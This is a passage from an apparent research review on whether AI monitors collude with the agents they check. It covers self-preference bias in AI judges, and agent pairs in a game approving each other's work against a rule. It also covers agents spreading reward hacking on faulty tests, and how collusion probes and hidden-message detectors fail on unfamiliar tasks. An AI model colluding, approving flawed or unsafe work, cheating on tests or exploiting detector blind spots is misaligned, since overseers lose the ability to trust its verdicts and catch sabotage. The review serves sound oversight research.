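A model can also respond differently to its own text without being asked who wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models from different companies answer the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is how uncertain the model was about the next token. Every model's predictions had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's.

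The difference was almost absent in models with around 2 billion parameters, and between 0.14 and 0.58 bits per token in models with around 70 billion. It appeared in models that had been further trained as assistants, but a version of Llama trained only to predict internet text had about the same entropy on Llama's answers as on other models' answers.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found that this reaction is separate from the ability to report on authorship. They told Llama 3.1 70B to think of something, such as a food, explain why it found it interesting, and then report whether somebody else had written the beginning of its answer. Sometimes the researchers wrote the first few words themselves, about a food they had chosen. The model apparently chose a topic while reading the question and later compared that choice with the answer. When the researchers altered its stored record of the question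 after it had finished answering, its report changed, although the answer was the same. The part of the model's internal activity that tracks surprise and entropy played no role in the change.

This suggests another reason why studies have reached different results. A model may process its own text differently from other text and still output "no" when asked whether it wrote it. The tests by Bai and colleagues would not detect this difference in processing. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because no experiment has yet measured both the processing and the answers in the same models on the same texts.

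*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise proposes that models may recognise their own output by checking it against what they intended to write. A monitor in a new session has no record of what the sender intended. It might form a similar intention if it reads the same instructions, but neither study tested this.

Lower entropy could lead to leniency, though the two are not the same. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite Wataoka and colleagues, who found that AI judges prefer text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so a judge could favour its own work without recognising it.

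### Leniency on work with a right answer

Code is convenient for measuring leniency because researchers can run it to see how good it really is. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models write solutions to 177 programming problems and then predict which of 5,685 tests each solution would pass. They divided the rate at which a model wrongly predicted a pass for its own code by its rate for code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

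GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code failed and 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code failed, a ratio of 20, which was by far the highest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a ratio of 6, and the other models' ratios ranged from 0.8 to 2.2. On simple instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas, all 12 ratios were between 0.98 and 1.47. For medical advice, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, they were between 0.7 and 1.5.

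GPT-5's ratio is high partly because its mistakes are hard to spot. Its code passed about 94% of the tests, so the remaining failures were often subtle. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with each of three other strong models, using only tests that both models' code had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code, but each comparison used fewer than 250 tests and the uncertainty is large.

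This still doesn't establish favouritism, because GPT-5 could be making an honest mistake. If it misread a problem when writing the code, it may misread the problem the same way when judging the code, and so find it correct.

Pombal and colleagues also asked nine of the judges whether they had written each piece of work. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for work a judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for work it didn't. The difference was much smaller on the other two tasks, at 1.16 against 1.09 for simple instructions and 1.01 against 0.78 for medical advice. Recognition may make judges lenient, especially on code, but the cause could also run the other way if models claim the better text. A judge that mistakes a bad program for a good one would then be more likely both to pass it and to claim it.

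A different control removes most of the apparent favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier experiments in which judges chose between their own answer and another model's. When the judge's answer was the worse one, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from a third model and counted how often the judge voted for the replacement. Judges often did, because they tend to vote badly on questions they can't answer themselves. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

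How much self-preference remained depended on the task. The control removed nearly all of it on a set of mathematics problems, about 80% on general instructions and about 68% on questions designed to provoke common misconceptions. More also remained in some of the bigger models. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own faulty programs an average vote of 26%, 10 percentage points more than it gave other models' faulty programs. Most of the models were from 2024, and none was as capable as GPT-5, so these results don't rule out a strong bias in newer models.

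Tests of newer models have found little favouritism, but they varied the named author or the company behind the work. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 rated transcripts less than 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written them. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more bias. *The Quiet Bundling*, from the newsletter freesystems, reports that coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not review their own company's code more favourably.

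### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a piece of code had little effect on how it rated the code. They showed models the same insecure code with a label saying that the model itself had written it, a label saying that another model had, or no label. Average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings changed much more when the code appeared in the conversation as something the model had just written.

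They tested ten models (the paper lists eleven) in three arrangements. In the first, the model rated a piece of work included in the user's message in a new conversation. In the second, the user asked the model to rate work it had produced in its previous reply. In the third, the model produced and rated the work in the same reply.

The settings covered several kinds of work:

- fixes for real software problems, which the researchers checked with tests
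- code that followed a planted comment asking for something unsafe
- actions on a computer, such as responding to a scam email or forwarding confidential documents
- short stories about moral dilemmas, and multiple-choice questions

When GPT-5 rated its own software fixes in a new conversation, its ratings separated failing patches from passing ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in its previous reply, and to 0.89 when it gave the rating in the same reply as the patch. The chance that a random failing patch would get a better rating than a random passing one therefore rose from about 1% to about 11%. Ratings went up more for failing patches than for passing ones.

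In one of the settings with unsafe code, models were five times as likely to approve the code when it appeared as their own. Claude Opus 4, for example, sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

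The bias was strongest when the model had produced the work itself and the work also appeared as its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared as its own replies, so the layout of the conversation isn't enough to produce the bias. GPT-5 also reached 0.99 on its own patches in a new conversation, so its own style isn't enough either. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that each of these two conditions lowers a model's entropy, and that entropy is lowest when both hold. It isn't known whether either effect causes the other. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend a decision they have already made, but they leave the mechanism open.

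Tests on stored examples can therefore make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a company collects flawed patches written by engineers and other models, and finds that its monitor rates nearly all of them below 5 out of 10. It decides to block anything below 5. In use, the monitor rates patches that it has just written, and its bias raises many flawed ones from 4 to 6, so they pass. The company's test gave no sign of this. Adding the monitor's own old patches to the collection would help only if the company also recreated the conversation in which the model wrote them. The bias can still appear in stored examples, as it did in 200 computer-use scenarios that the researchers had prepared in advance.

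Khullar and colleagues recommend having a separate copy read the work in a new conversation, which avoids most of this problem. The copy could still be lenient in other ways. Their AUROC compares GPT-5's failing patches with its passing ones, so a bias that raised the scores of both equally would not affect it. Pombal and colleagues presented code without any earlier conversation and still found that GPT-5 passed far more of its own failures.

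### From leniency to collusion

None of these studies measured collusion. The table shows what each one did measure.

| Study | Recognition | Leniency |
|---|---|---|
| St. Amand and colleagues | Yes | Only a change in preference, not checked against real quality |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Dietrich | Yes, of four models | No |
| Asvin G. and Lindsey | Yes, both reported and unreported | No |
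| Pombal and colleagues | Yes, for nine judges | Yes |
| Roytburg and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Khullar and colleagues | Only indirectly | Yes |

If the sender's own model writes the 50 planted flaws in the overseers' test, and they reach the monitor in the same way as real work, a lenient monitor will approve too many of them and fail. A colluding monitor may still pass if it can tell which flaws were planted. If other authors write the flaws, both monitors may pass.

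Khullar and colleagues conclude that a failure resembling collusion is not decisive evidence that a model is scheming, because they saw such a failure in models that were very unlikely to be pursuing hidden aims.

Style can therefore partly substitute for a planted cue, but how much depends on the model and the task in ways that nobody can yet predict. GPT-5 was about one and a half times as likely to overrate its own medical advice as other models' advice, and 20 times as likely to overrate its own code as other models' code. A company that had tested it only on medical advice would not have known how much more lenient it was on its own code.

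## Whether monitors collude without any hidden message

A monitor can approve work it should have rejected because it gains more by approving, even if it reads no cue and has no bias towards its own model's work. Shi, Zhang and Yang studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), using a game in which pairs of AI agents repeatedly checked each other's work. Two later studies used the same game, one to find out what ends the collusion and the other to train agents not to collude.

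### A rule the agents cannot satisfy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, such as testing a Python function, searching a database or extracting records. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete log of tool calls.

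Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PROVE* why the agents can't meet this condition. The agents have five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each, so only about 1,000 characters get through, while a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000. The rule therefore requires them to reject the work every time, however good it is.

The reward, however, depends only on whether the verdicts are accurate:

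R = 10 × (1[v_A = y_B] + 1[v_B = y_A])

Here v_A is Alice's verdict on Bob's work and y_B is the correct verdict. The term 1[v_A = y_B] is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, and the other term does the same for Bob's verdict. Both agents receive R.

Cahyono (2026) prints one episode in *Sticky Collusion*. Bob had tested a function that checks passwords and found a bug, because it turned away a valid password of exactly eight characters. Bob's message explained the bug clearly but couldn't include the log. Suppose that Bob was right, and that Alice's own answer was right too. Each agent's reward then depends on the verdicts as follows:

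| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts | 20 | 10 |
| Alice rejects | 10 | 0 |

If both follow the rule, they get nothing, and the feedback marks both verdicts as wrong.

Alice can't be certain that Bob is right, but the model that Luo and colleagues studied solved about 87% of its tasks. Accepting therefore earns 0.87 × 10 = 8.7 points on average, and rejecting earns 1.3. Over ten episodes, a pair that always accepts can expect 174 points, while a pair that always follows the rule can expect 26. The instructions told the agents to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, so they were not allowed to break it for the extra points.

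Alice's verdict adds the same number of points whatever Bob does. The agents don't have to predict each other's choices, so they don't need a focal point or a code. The researchers call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log, but each agent has sufficient reason of its own to accept.

### Three routes to mutual approval

Shi and colleagues tested ten models. According to *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a report on the study in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, collusion appeared in 66% of all episodes and about 94% of the ten-episode sequences, and it became the norm in 79% of sequences. The report describes three routes to collusion and, for each, names a model in which it was common.

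| Route | How both agents come to accept | Model in which it was common |
|---|---|---|
| Open negotiation | They agree in their messages to accept without the log | Gemini 3.7 Flash (90%) |
| Following the partner | One accepts and earns the reward, and the other then lowers its standard | GPT-5.6 Luna (62.5%) |
| Silent parallel choice | Each decides separately to disregard the rule | Claude Opus 4.6 (68%) |

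Overseers could detect the first route by reading the messages, or block it by preventing the sender and monitor from communicating. The third route leaves nothing to intercept, and it is the most relevant to a monitor that sees only finished work.

The reward explains the direction of the drift better than the amount of drift. Luo and colleagues calculated collusion rates for the ten models on ten of the study's 50 sequences, using records that Shi and colleagues released. The rates ranged from 14% of episodes for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Yet Gemma solved 86% of its tasks and Gemini solved 83.5%, so Gemma's agents had at least as much to gain from accepting. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and colluded in 82% of episodes.

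Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when Shi and colleagues rewarded agents just for accepting. This result is also hard to explain by reward alone, because both schemes rewarded accepting. The newspaper's explanation is that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as a way to judge the work correctly.

Luo and colleagues found such justifications in the private notes that agents write after each episode. Of 100 agents based on the open model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents that were still rejecting, 64% accepted in the next episode after writing such a note, compared with 11% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%. The notes may cause the change or may record a decision the model would have made anyway.

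*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides separate evidence that agents follow one another. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, so they probably took a method from the record as well as permission. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These agents were doing the work rather than checking it, so the experiment shows how rule-breaking spreads between senders but is weaker evidence about monitors.

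Not every agent goes along with its peers. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Some found a way to cheat and shared it, but others audited the false proofs, warned their peers and filed complaints.

### What survives the end of the reward

If agents collude for a reward, stopping the reward should stop the collusion. Cahyono tested this with three models and a shorter version of the game with only code tasks and two rounds of messages. For each model, Cahyono saved the full histories of 15 pairs once they had accepted each other's work twice, then continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

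| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

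Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude in any of their 450 episodes, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to continue it. In the penalty row, each acceptance without the log carried a 10-point penalty. If partners were right 87% of the time here too, accepting averaged −1.3 points and rejecting still averaged 1.3, yet two of the models hardly changed. Cahyono continued only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes, and slower pairs might have stopped more readily.

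The agents did more than repeat their earlier verdicts. Cahyono ended the same histories before the first mutual acceptance, when they consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. The agents' first verdict under the new rule was to accept in 88 of 90 cases.

Replacing one agent had different effects depending on the reward. Once it had stopped, the remaining agent still accepted work without the log in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table, while the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with two of 15 when both agents were new. With Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with four of 15. (New DeepSeek pairs colluded so quickly that keeping an experienced agent made no difference.)

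Collusion still returned in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. A monitor from another developer can also learn to collude if it earns the same reward for the same verdicts.

Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion, but removing only one part of that memory usually did not. DeepSeek's agents still colluded in at least 99% of episodes after losing either their old messages, their private notes or the reasons for their past verdicts. GPT-6-Luna's agents stopped colluding when they lost their old messages. Removing the private notes had little effect on any of the three models, so the notes don't seem to sustain collusion, though the findings of Luo and colleagues suggest that they help to start it.

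The most effective change was lifting the message limit, which made it possible to follow the rule. Cahyono did this and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice, who had been approving Bob's work without looking at it, accepted only two of 135 faulty pieces.

### Training agents to keep the rule

Luo and colleagues kept the message limit and retrained the agents with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. So they first had to choose a reward that wouldn't teach the same bad behaviour.

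The obvious choice is to reward accuracy and add a penalty λ for accepting bad work. Accepting then earns 1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it isn't, while rejecting earns −1 or 1. If the work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log still does better by accepting whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

To make rejecting worthwhile, the penalty has to be more than 11 times the ordinary reward at p = 0.87 and more than 196 times at p = 0.99. Agents therefore become harder to deter from approving work they haven't checked as they get better at their tasks.

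Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded agents for having evidence. An agent with the complete log received 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. An agent without it received −1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so rejecting was better for every value of p. A simple program checked whether the complete log had arrived by comparing it with the messages, so the training didn't depend on another AI model's judgement.

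The open model Qwen3.6-27B was trained on 192 interactions of six episodes each. The agents still saw the original points and feedback, but they now rejected more often, so the points and feedback contradicted them more often. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New sequences, ten episodes | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Reworded rule, six episodes | 51.7% | 0.0% |
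| Limit of 100 characters, six episodes | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Limit of 400 characters, six episodes | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| One trained and one untrained agent, ten episodes | 65.0% | 8.5% |

All these tests used the same ten sequences, so the 1.0% is a single episode out of 100. The trained agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, almost the same as the 87.0% before training.

A model that had learned to reject everything would also score well in this table. Luo and colleagues ruled that out by running the game with room for the log. When the trained model received the complete log, it accepted 92.3% of the time, about as often as before training. It accepted without a complete, exact log in 33% of its verdicts, down from 47.5%. In nearly two-thirds of those acceptances, it had received either a complete log in a slightly different format or at least 90% of the log.

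### New wording and new tasks

All of these tests used kinds of task that also appeared in training. The game has three task families, and Luo and colleagues trained on 40 sequences and tested on ten others from the same collection. They describe transfer to other checking rules as an open question. Training on two families and testing on the third would have directly tested transfer between tasks.

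Cahyono also ran a small pilot on another task family, without training any models, in which GPT-6-Luna searched databases instead of testing code. Five pairs colluded, and Cahyono continued their histories under most of the same conditions. Collusion again survived when the reward stopped without notice, in 12 of 25 episodes, and wiping the agents' memory again ended it. But telling the agents that the reward had stopped reduced collusion to one episode in 25, compared with 56% on code. An audit message reduced it to one in 20. Someone who had tested only code tasks would have underestimated how well both messages worked on database searches, though five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the difference.

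Vaid's results on whether cheating carries over to a new problem are mixed, even within programming. Within one conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

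Research on training good conduct more generally has also found that transfer depends on the method. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on cases resembling a test of misconduct improved its behaviour on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, or on documents about the principles it should follow, improved its behaviour in quite different situations. The researchers don't claim that this would prevent a model from learning to cheat where its training rewards cheating.

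OpenAI had less success with a related method. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on stories about well-behaved AI systems made no significant difference, on average, to how the model behaved as an agent. The model scored best on a test of collusion between agents but worst on another test. Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

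### From a skipped check to passed sabotage

The agents in this game broke a checking rule to earn a reward. They didn't help anyone pass an attack, and the reward gave them no reason to, since they would have lost points for accepting work they knew was wrong. They also could have followed the rule only by rejecting everything, and Cahyono regards accepting a summary in that position as a reasonable adaptation.

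Cahyono looked for worse conduct in GPT-6-Luna agents that had already colluded and found little. When an auditor asked whether the log had arrived, the agents covered for their partner in none of 60 answers. When Bob admitted that an answer might be wrong and asked for a favour, Alice accepted the wrong work in only two of 27 cases.

A monitor that skips its checks can let sabotage through without knowing it. Before training, Luo and colleagues' agents accepted about 81% of the incorrect work they reviewed when the log couldn't reach them. In an untrusted monitor, this would be a mistake rather than collusion. It is also easier to catch, because a monitor that approves work without checking it will approve most of the 50 flaws the overseers planted too.

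The verdicts didn't depend on a hidden feature of the work, so standardising the work would not have prevented any of this. Removing cues therefore doesn't rule out collusion. The copies that Rivera and colleagues trained also colluded without a cue, but the researchers had taught them to. The agents in Shi's game became lax on their own, but they had no sabotage to hide. No experiment here shows a model learning from ordinary rewards to approve sabotage it recognises.

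Starting a new session for each review would remove the memory that sustains collusion in this game, but this would not help if the company had already trained the monitor on a similar reward. Suppose 99% of code changes are sound, and the company rewards the monitor for verdicts that turn out to be right. When the monitor can't properly check a change, approving it is more likely to earn the reward. Training could build that habit into the monitor's weights, which carry over to every new session.

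## Whether collusion detectors work on unfamiliar tasks

Overseers who can't prevent a sender and monitor from colluding can try to detect the collusion. Some methods look for effects on the monitor's behaviour. Others train a detector on known cases from a particular kind of task, and the detector may fail on other kinds. Researchers met this problem years ago when they looked for hidden messages in photographs.

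### Cover-source mismatch

To train a detector of hidden messages in images, researchers collect ordinary pictures, hide messages in copies of them and teach the detector to tell the two apart. Hiding a message changes the pixels very little, so the detector must find a faint pattern in the picture's noise. But the noise also depends on the camera, the compression and any filters, so a detector that has learned how noise looks in its training pictures can fail on pictures from other sources. Specialists call this cover-source mismatch, where the "cover" is the innocent object that carries the message. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019) point out in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* that detectors work very well in the laboratory, where the training and test pictures are alike.

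Singh, Sur and Mitra (2021), in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis*, measured how much a mismatch costs. Their error rate is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at the best threshold:

P_E = min ½(P_FA + P_MD)

Perfect detection scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5. The detector was trained on photographs from two standard collections and tested on new photographs from one of them. ImageNet, used for comparison, is larger and more varied.

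| Training pictures | Test pictures | Hiding method in the test | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard collections | Standard collection | Same as in training | 0.08 |
| Standard collections | Standard collection | Different | 0.33 |
| Standard collections | ImageNet | Same as in training | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | Standard collection | Same as in training | 0.39 |

Detectors were harmed more by a new source of pictures than by a new hiding method. If the same were true of code, moving a detector to another programming language could harm it more than changing the cue would.

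The choice of training examples also affected the detector's accuracy. When Singh and colleagues trained it on the hardest of four hiding methods, its error was between 0.14 and 0.18 on all four. It lost some accuracy on the easy methods but avoided the worst failures.

To handle mismatched pictures, some researchers train a detector on as wide a variety of pictures as possible. Others train a separate detector for each type of picture and use the one whose training pictures are closest to the suspect ones. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías doubted that any collection could represent all possible pictures, so they designed a check that warns when a detector is unreliable. They hide an extra random message in each suspect picture and give the result to a second classifier, which has learned to tell pictures with one message from pictures with two. If the original detector found no message in a picture,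 the second classifier should classify the altered version as containing one. When the two results often conflict, the original detector is probably unreliable on those pictures.

The check can't catch a picture that both classifiers misjudge in a consistent way. It also requires knowing the hiding method, since somebody has to use that method to add the extra message. Overseers of a language model usually wouldn't know how the sender encodes its cue.

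A later remedy changes the training pictures to resemble the test pictures. In *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2024) attribute the mismatch mainly to how pictures are processed, especially sharpening and noise removal. They learn a filter that gives unprocessed photographs noise like that of the suspect pictures, then train a detector on the filtered photographs. The method doesn't require knowing which suspect pictures contain messages, and in their experiments it could outperform earlier remedies. But it also assumes a known hiding method, and the filter can't imitate some operations, such as resizing.

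Detectors of messages hidden in text have a similar weakness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* reviews 60 of them and finds that researchers mostly test on film reviews, tweets and news articles rather than code or experiment plans. Few of the detectors use large language models, although the methods for hiding messages now do. The survey lists unrealistic evaluations and the lack of a common benchmark among the field's open problems.

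### From committees to blackjack

A detector that uses only a model's finished work has to handle all the ways that work differs between tasks. A probe uses the model's internal activations instead. If models represent collusion in much the same way across tasks, a probe trained on one task might detect it on another.

Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark to test whether collusion detectors work on unfamiliar tasks. In its training task, a committee of four AI agents discusses a case, such as which patient should receive a liver, and votes for one of two options. The 50 cases come from 17 fields. In one version of each case, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option, and they plan together in a private channel before the discussion. In the other version, all four agents are honest. The researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted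 as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

The probe works in three steps. It records the activations at the last token of an agent's message, from layers in the middle of the model. A logistic regression then finds the direction **d** in which the colluders' activations differ most clearly from the honest agents'. For a new agent j with activations **z**ⱼ, the suspicion score is

sⱼ = **z**ⱼ · **d**

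which measures how far the activations lie in that direction.

This gives one score per agent, but the overseers need one verdict on the group. Rose and colleagues compared five ways of combining the agents' data:

- take the highest score
- subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest
- give a small classifier four summary figures, such as the spread of the scores and their average
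- sort the agents by score and give a classifier their full activations
- ignore the scores and measure how similar the agents' activations are to each other

Suppose the four scores are 3, 2.5, 0.5 and 0. The highest is 3, and the difference between the average of the top two and the average of the bottom two is 2.75 − 0.25 = 2.5. If one honest agent behaves oddly and the scores are 3, 0, 0 and 0, the highest score is still 3 but the difference falls to 1.5. The difference is therefore less affected by a single odd agent, but it assumes exactly two colluders. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best for every number of colluders and strength of signal.

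They then tested the probes on six other kinds of task without retraining them. In the task most similar to a sender working with its monitor, an agent submits code with a planted security flaw, and one of three reviewers has agreed to comment only on cosmetic matters. They also tested the probes on blackjack, where one player counts cards and tells a partner through casual table talk when to bet heavily. The two privately agree on a new code before each of 20 sessions.

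The table shows the AUROC for the method that subtracts the bottom pair from the top pair. A dash means no usable collusion runs were left, because the model refused or failed to collude.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Building and releasing software | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Stock recommendations | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 | – |
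| Knowledge-base entries | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | – |
| Research report | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| News article | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.73 | – |
| Blackjack | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Much of the probes' ability clearly carried over, but the amount varied by task and model. Each of the first six rows has at most six collusion runs and six honest runs per model. That gives at most 36 pairs, so one wrongly ordered pair changes the AUROC by at least about 0.03.

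Rose and colleagues found that the best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack for every model, but the best method was not always the same one. For gpt-oss-20b, comparing the agents' activations with each other scored 0.99, while the other four methods scored between 0.40 and 0.77. The same comparison scored only 0.28 on Qwen's software releases, which means it usually ranked honest runs as more suspicious than collusive ones. Overseers with a new task and no labelled cases would have to pick a method without knowing which of these results to expect.

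Group size also affected detection. When Rose and colleagues doubled the number of Qwen agents to eight but kept two colluders, the scores of four of the methods fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.51–0.64 on the six other kinds of task. On blackjack, all five methods stayed at almost 1.00. Any method that compares suspicious agents with the rest would have more trouble with just a sender and a monitor, because if both collude, there is no honest agent to compare them with.

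On blackjack, the probes had an advantage over models that only read the table talk. Qwen3-32B caught one of the 20 collusive sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 sessions as suspicious, including the 20 honest ones. After seeing examples of committee collusion, which the probes had trained on, Claude caught 11 of the 20 collusive sessions with no false alarms. With examples of signalling in blackjack, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms. A strong model could therefore find these signals in the text, but unlike the probes, it needed examples from the same task.

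Recall at a strict false-alarm limit was much lower outside blackjack. For Llama 3.1 70B, Rose and colleagues' best method caught 38% of collusion on the six other kinds of task at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman reran the benchmark's code and pooled the six kinds, using one threshold for all of them. The best method for each model then had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, but a recall of only 17% to 23%. These recall figures are rough because the threshold was set on at most 36 honest runs.

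### Collusion that nobody instructed

In all these tests, the colluding models had instructions to collude. Overseers worry more about a sender and monitor that start colluding without instructions, perhaps because of something the models learned in training.

Rose and colleagues therefore tried their probes on the game by Shi and colleagues. They ran 480 episodes with Qwen agents, and in 229 at least one agent broke the rule by accepting work without the complete log. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. The method that compared the agents' activations with each other had an AUROC of 0.64, and the classifier that used the sorted activations had 0.73.

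Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasons the agents gave for their verdicts and their later reflections, and found that they put the coordination into words in only two of the 229 collusive episodes. That would make these episodes very hard to catch by reading. But Mohsin and Rahman found that the text did reveal collusion in episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. A simple word-counting classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on those episodes, while their own probe, used without retraining, had 0.50. They explain that these agents discussed the collusion openly in their messages.

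The two results are compatible because they cover different episodes and different texts. Some models in Shi's study negotiated openly, while others silently made the same choice. Explanations and reflections can also leave out what the agents said to each other earlier. Whether reading or probing works better may therefore depend on how a model comes to collude, and overseers would not know that in advance.

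The probes did poorly on this game, but they might still detect a sender and monitor that collude deliberately. Rose and colleagues leave open whether the agents in the game did so or just judged badly. The reward encouraged the agents to skip the check, so they may never have been in the internal state the probes were trained to detect, in which an agent pursues a secret plan with a partner.

Rose and colleagues tried one more setting without instructions, a shared message board where one agent could help another break the rules. Only four agents in 1,152 runs gave such help, too few to judge a detector by.

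### Three pitfalls in testing detectors

In a November 2026 study, Mohsin and Rahman question what even the successful probes had detected. The abstract lists 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes, but the main committee test uses 2,900 (1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 episodes without any). The committee episodes reuse NARCBench's 50 cases, and the code-review episodes are the board votes on faulty code changes. The open model Qwen3-14B played all the agents in the main tests, in committees of three to eight.

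Mohsin and Rahman note that colluders in the usual test differ from honest agents in three ways: they have received an instruction, have a goal that honest agents lack, and have decided to act on it. A probe can separate the two groups by detecting any of these differences, and a high AUROC doesn't reveal which one it used. To find out, a test needs groups that differ in some of these ways but not others.

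Some agents in the researchers' comparison groups received the same instruction to collude, plus a sentence telling them they had decided against it, and then refused in the private channel. Others coordinated privately for an honest reason, or openly said they preferred the option the colluders wanted. The researchers used these groups to identify three pitfalls.

After a vote, a detector can find successful collusion by looking at the votes, because Mohsin and Rahman count a collusion attempt as successful when every colluder votes for the chosen option. On the committee task, a rule that raised the alarm whenever any agent voted for that option had an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. The scores of AI judges that read the discussion fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote. NARCBench scores its committee task after the vote, so its perfect results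 there are partly due to the votes being visible.

For a sender and monitor, the corresponding outcome is the monitor's approval. A test would have the same problem if the monitor approved flawed code in every collusive pair and rejected it in every honest pair, because any detector that saw the verdict could pass.

**The detectors respond to the instructions agents are given, whether or not the agents collude.** Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe with NARCBench's recipe and tested whether it could tell colluders from agents who had refused to collude. Its AUROC was 0.46, about the same as guessing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 6% of attempts before the vote. They also rebuilt AcMAS, another group's detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents who had coordinated honestly, but only 19%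 of agents who had no special instructions.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained their own probe, including refusers and honest coordinators among its examples of innocent behaviour. It seemed to solve the problem, with a recall of 86% at 1% false alarms and an AUROC of 1.00 for telling colluders from refusers. But the refusers' prompt contained the extra sentence about their decision, and the probe could have been detecting that sentence. When they removed the instruction, the extra sentence and the private messages, and had the model process the same public messages again, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

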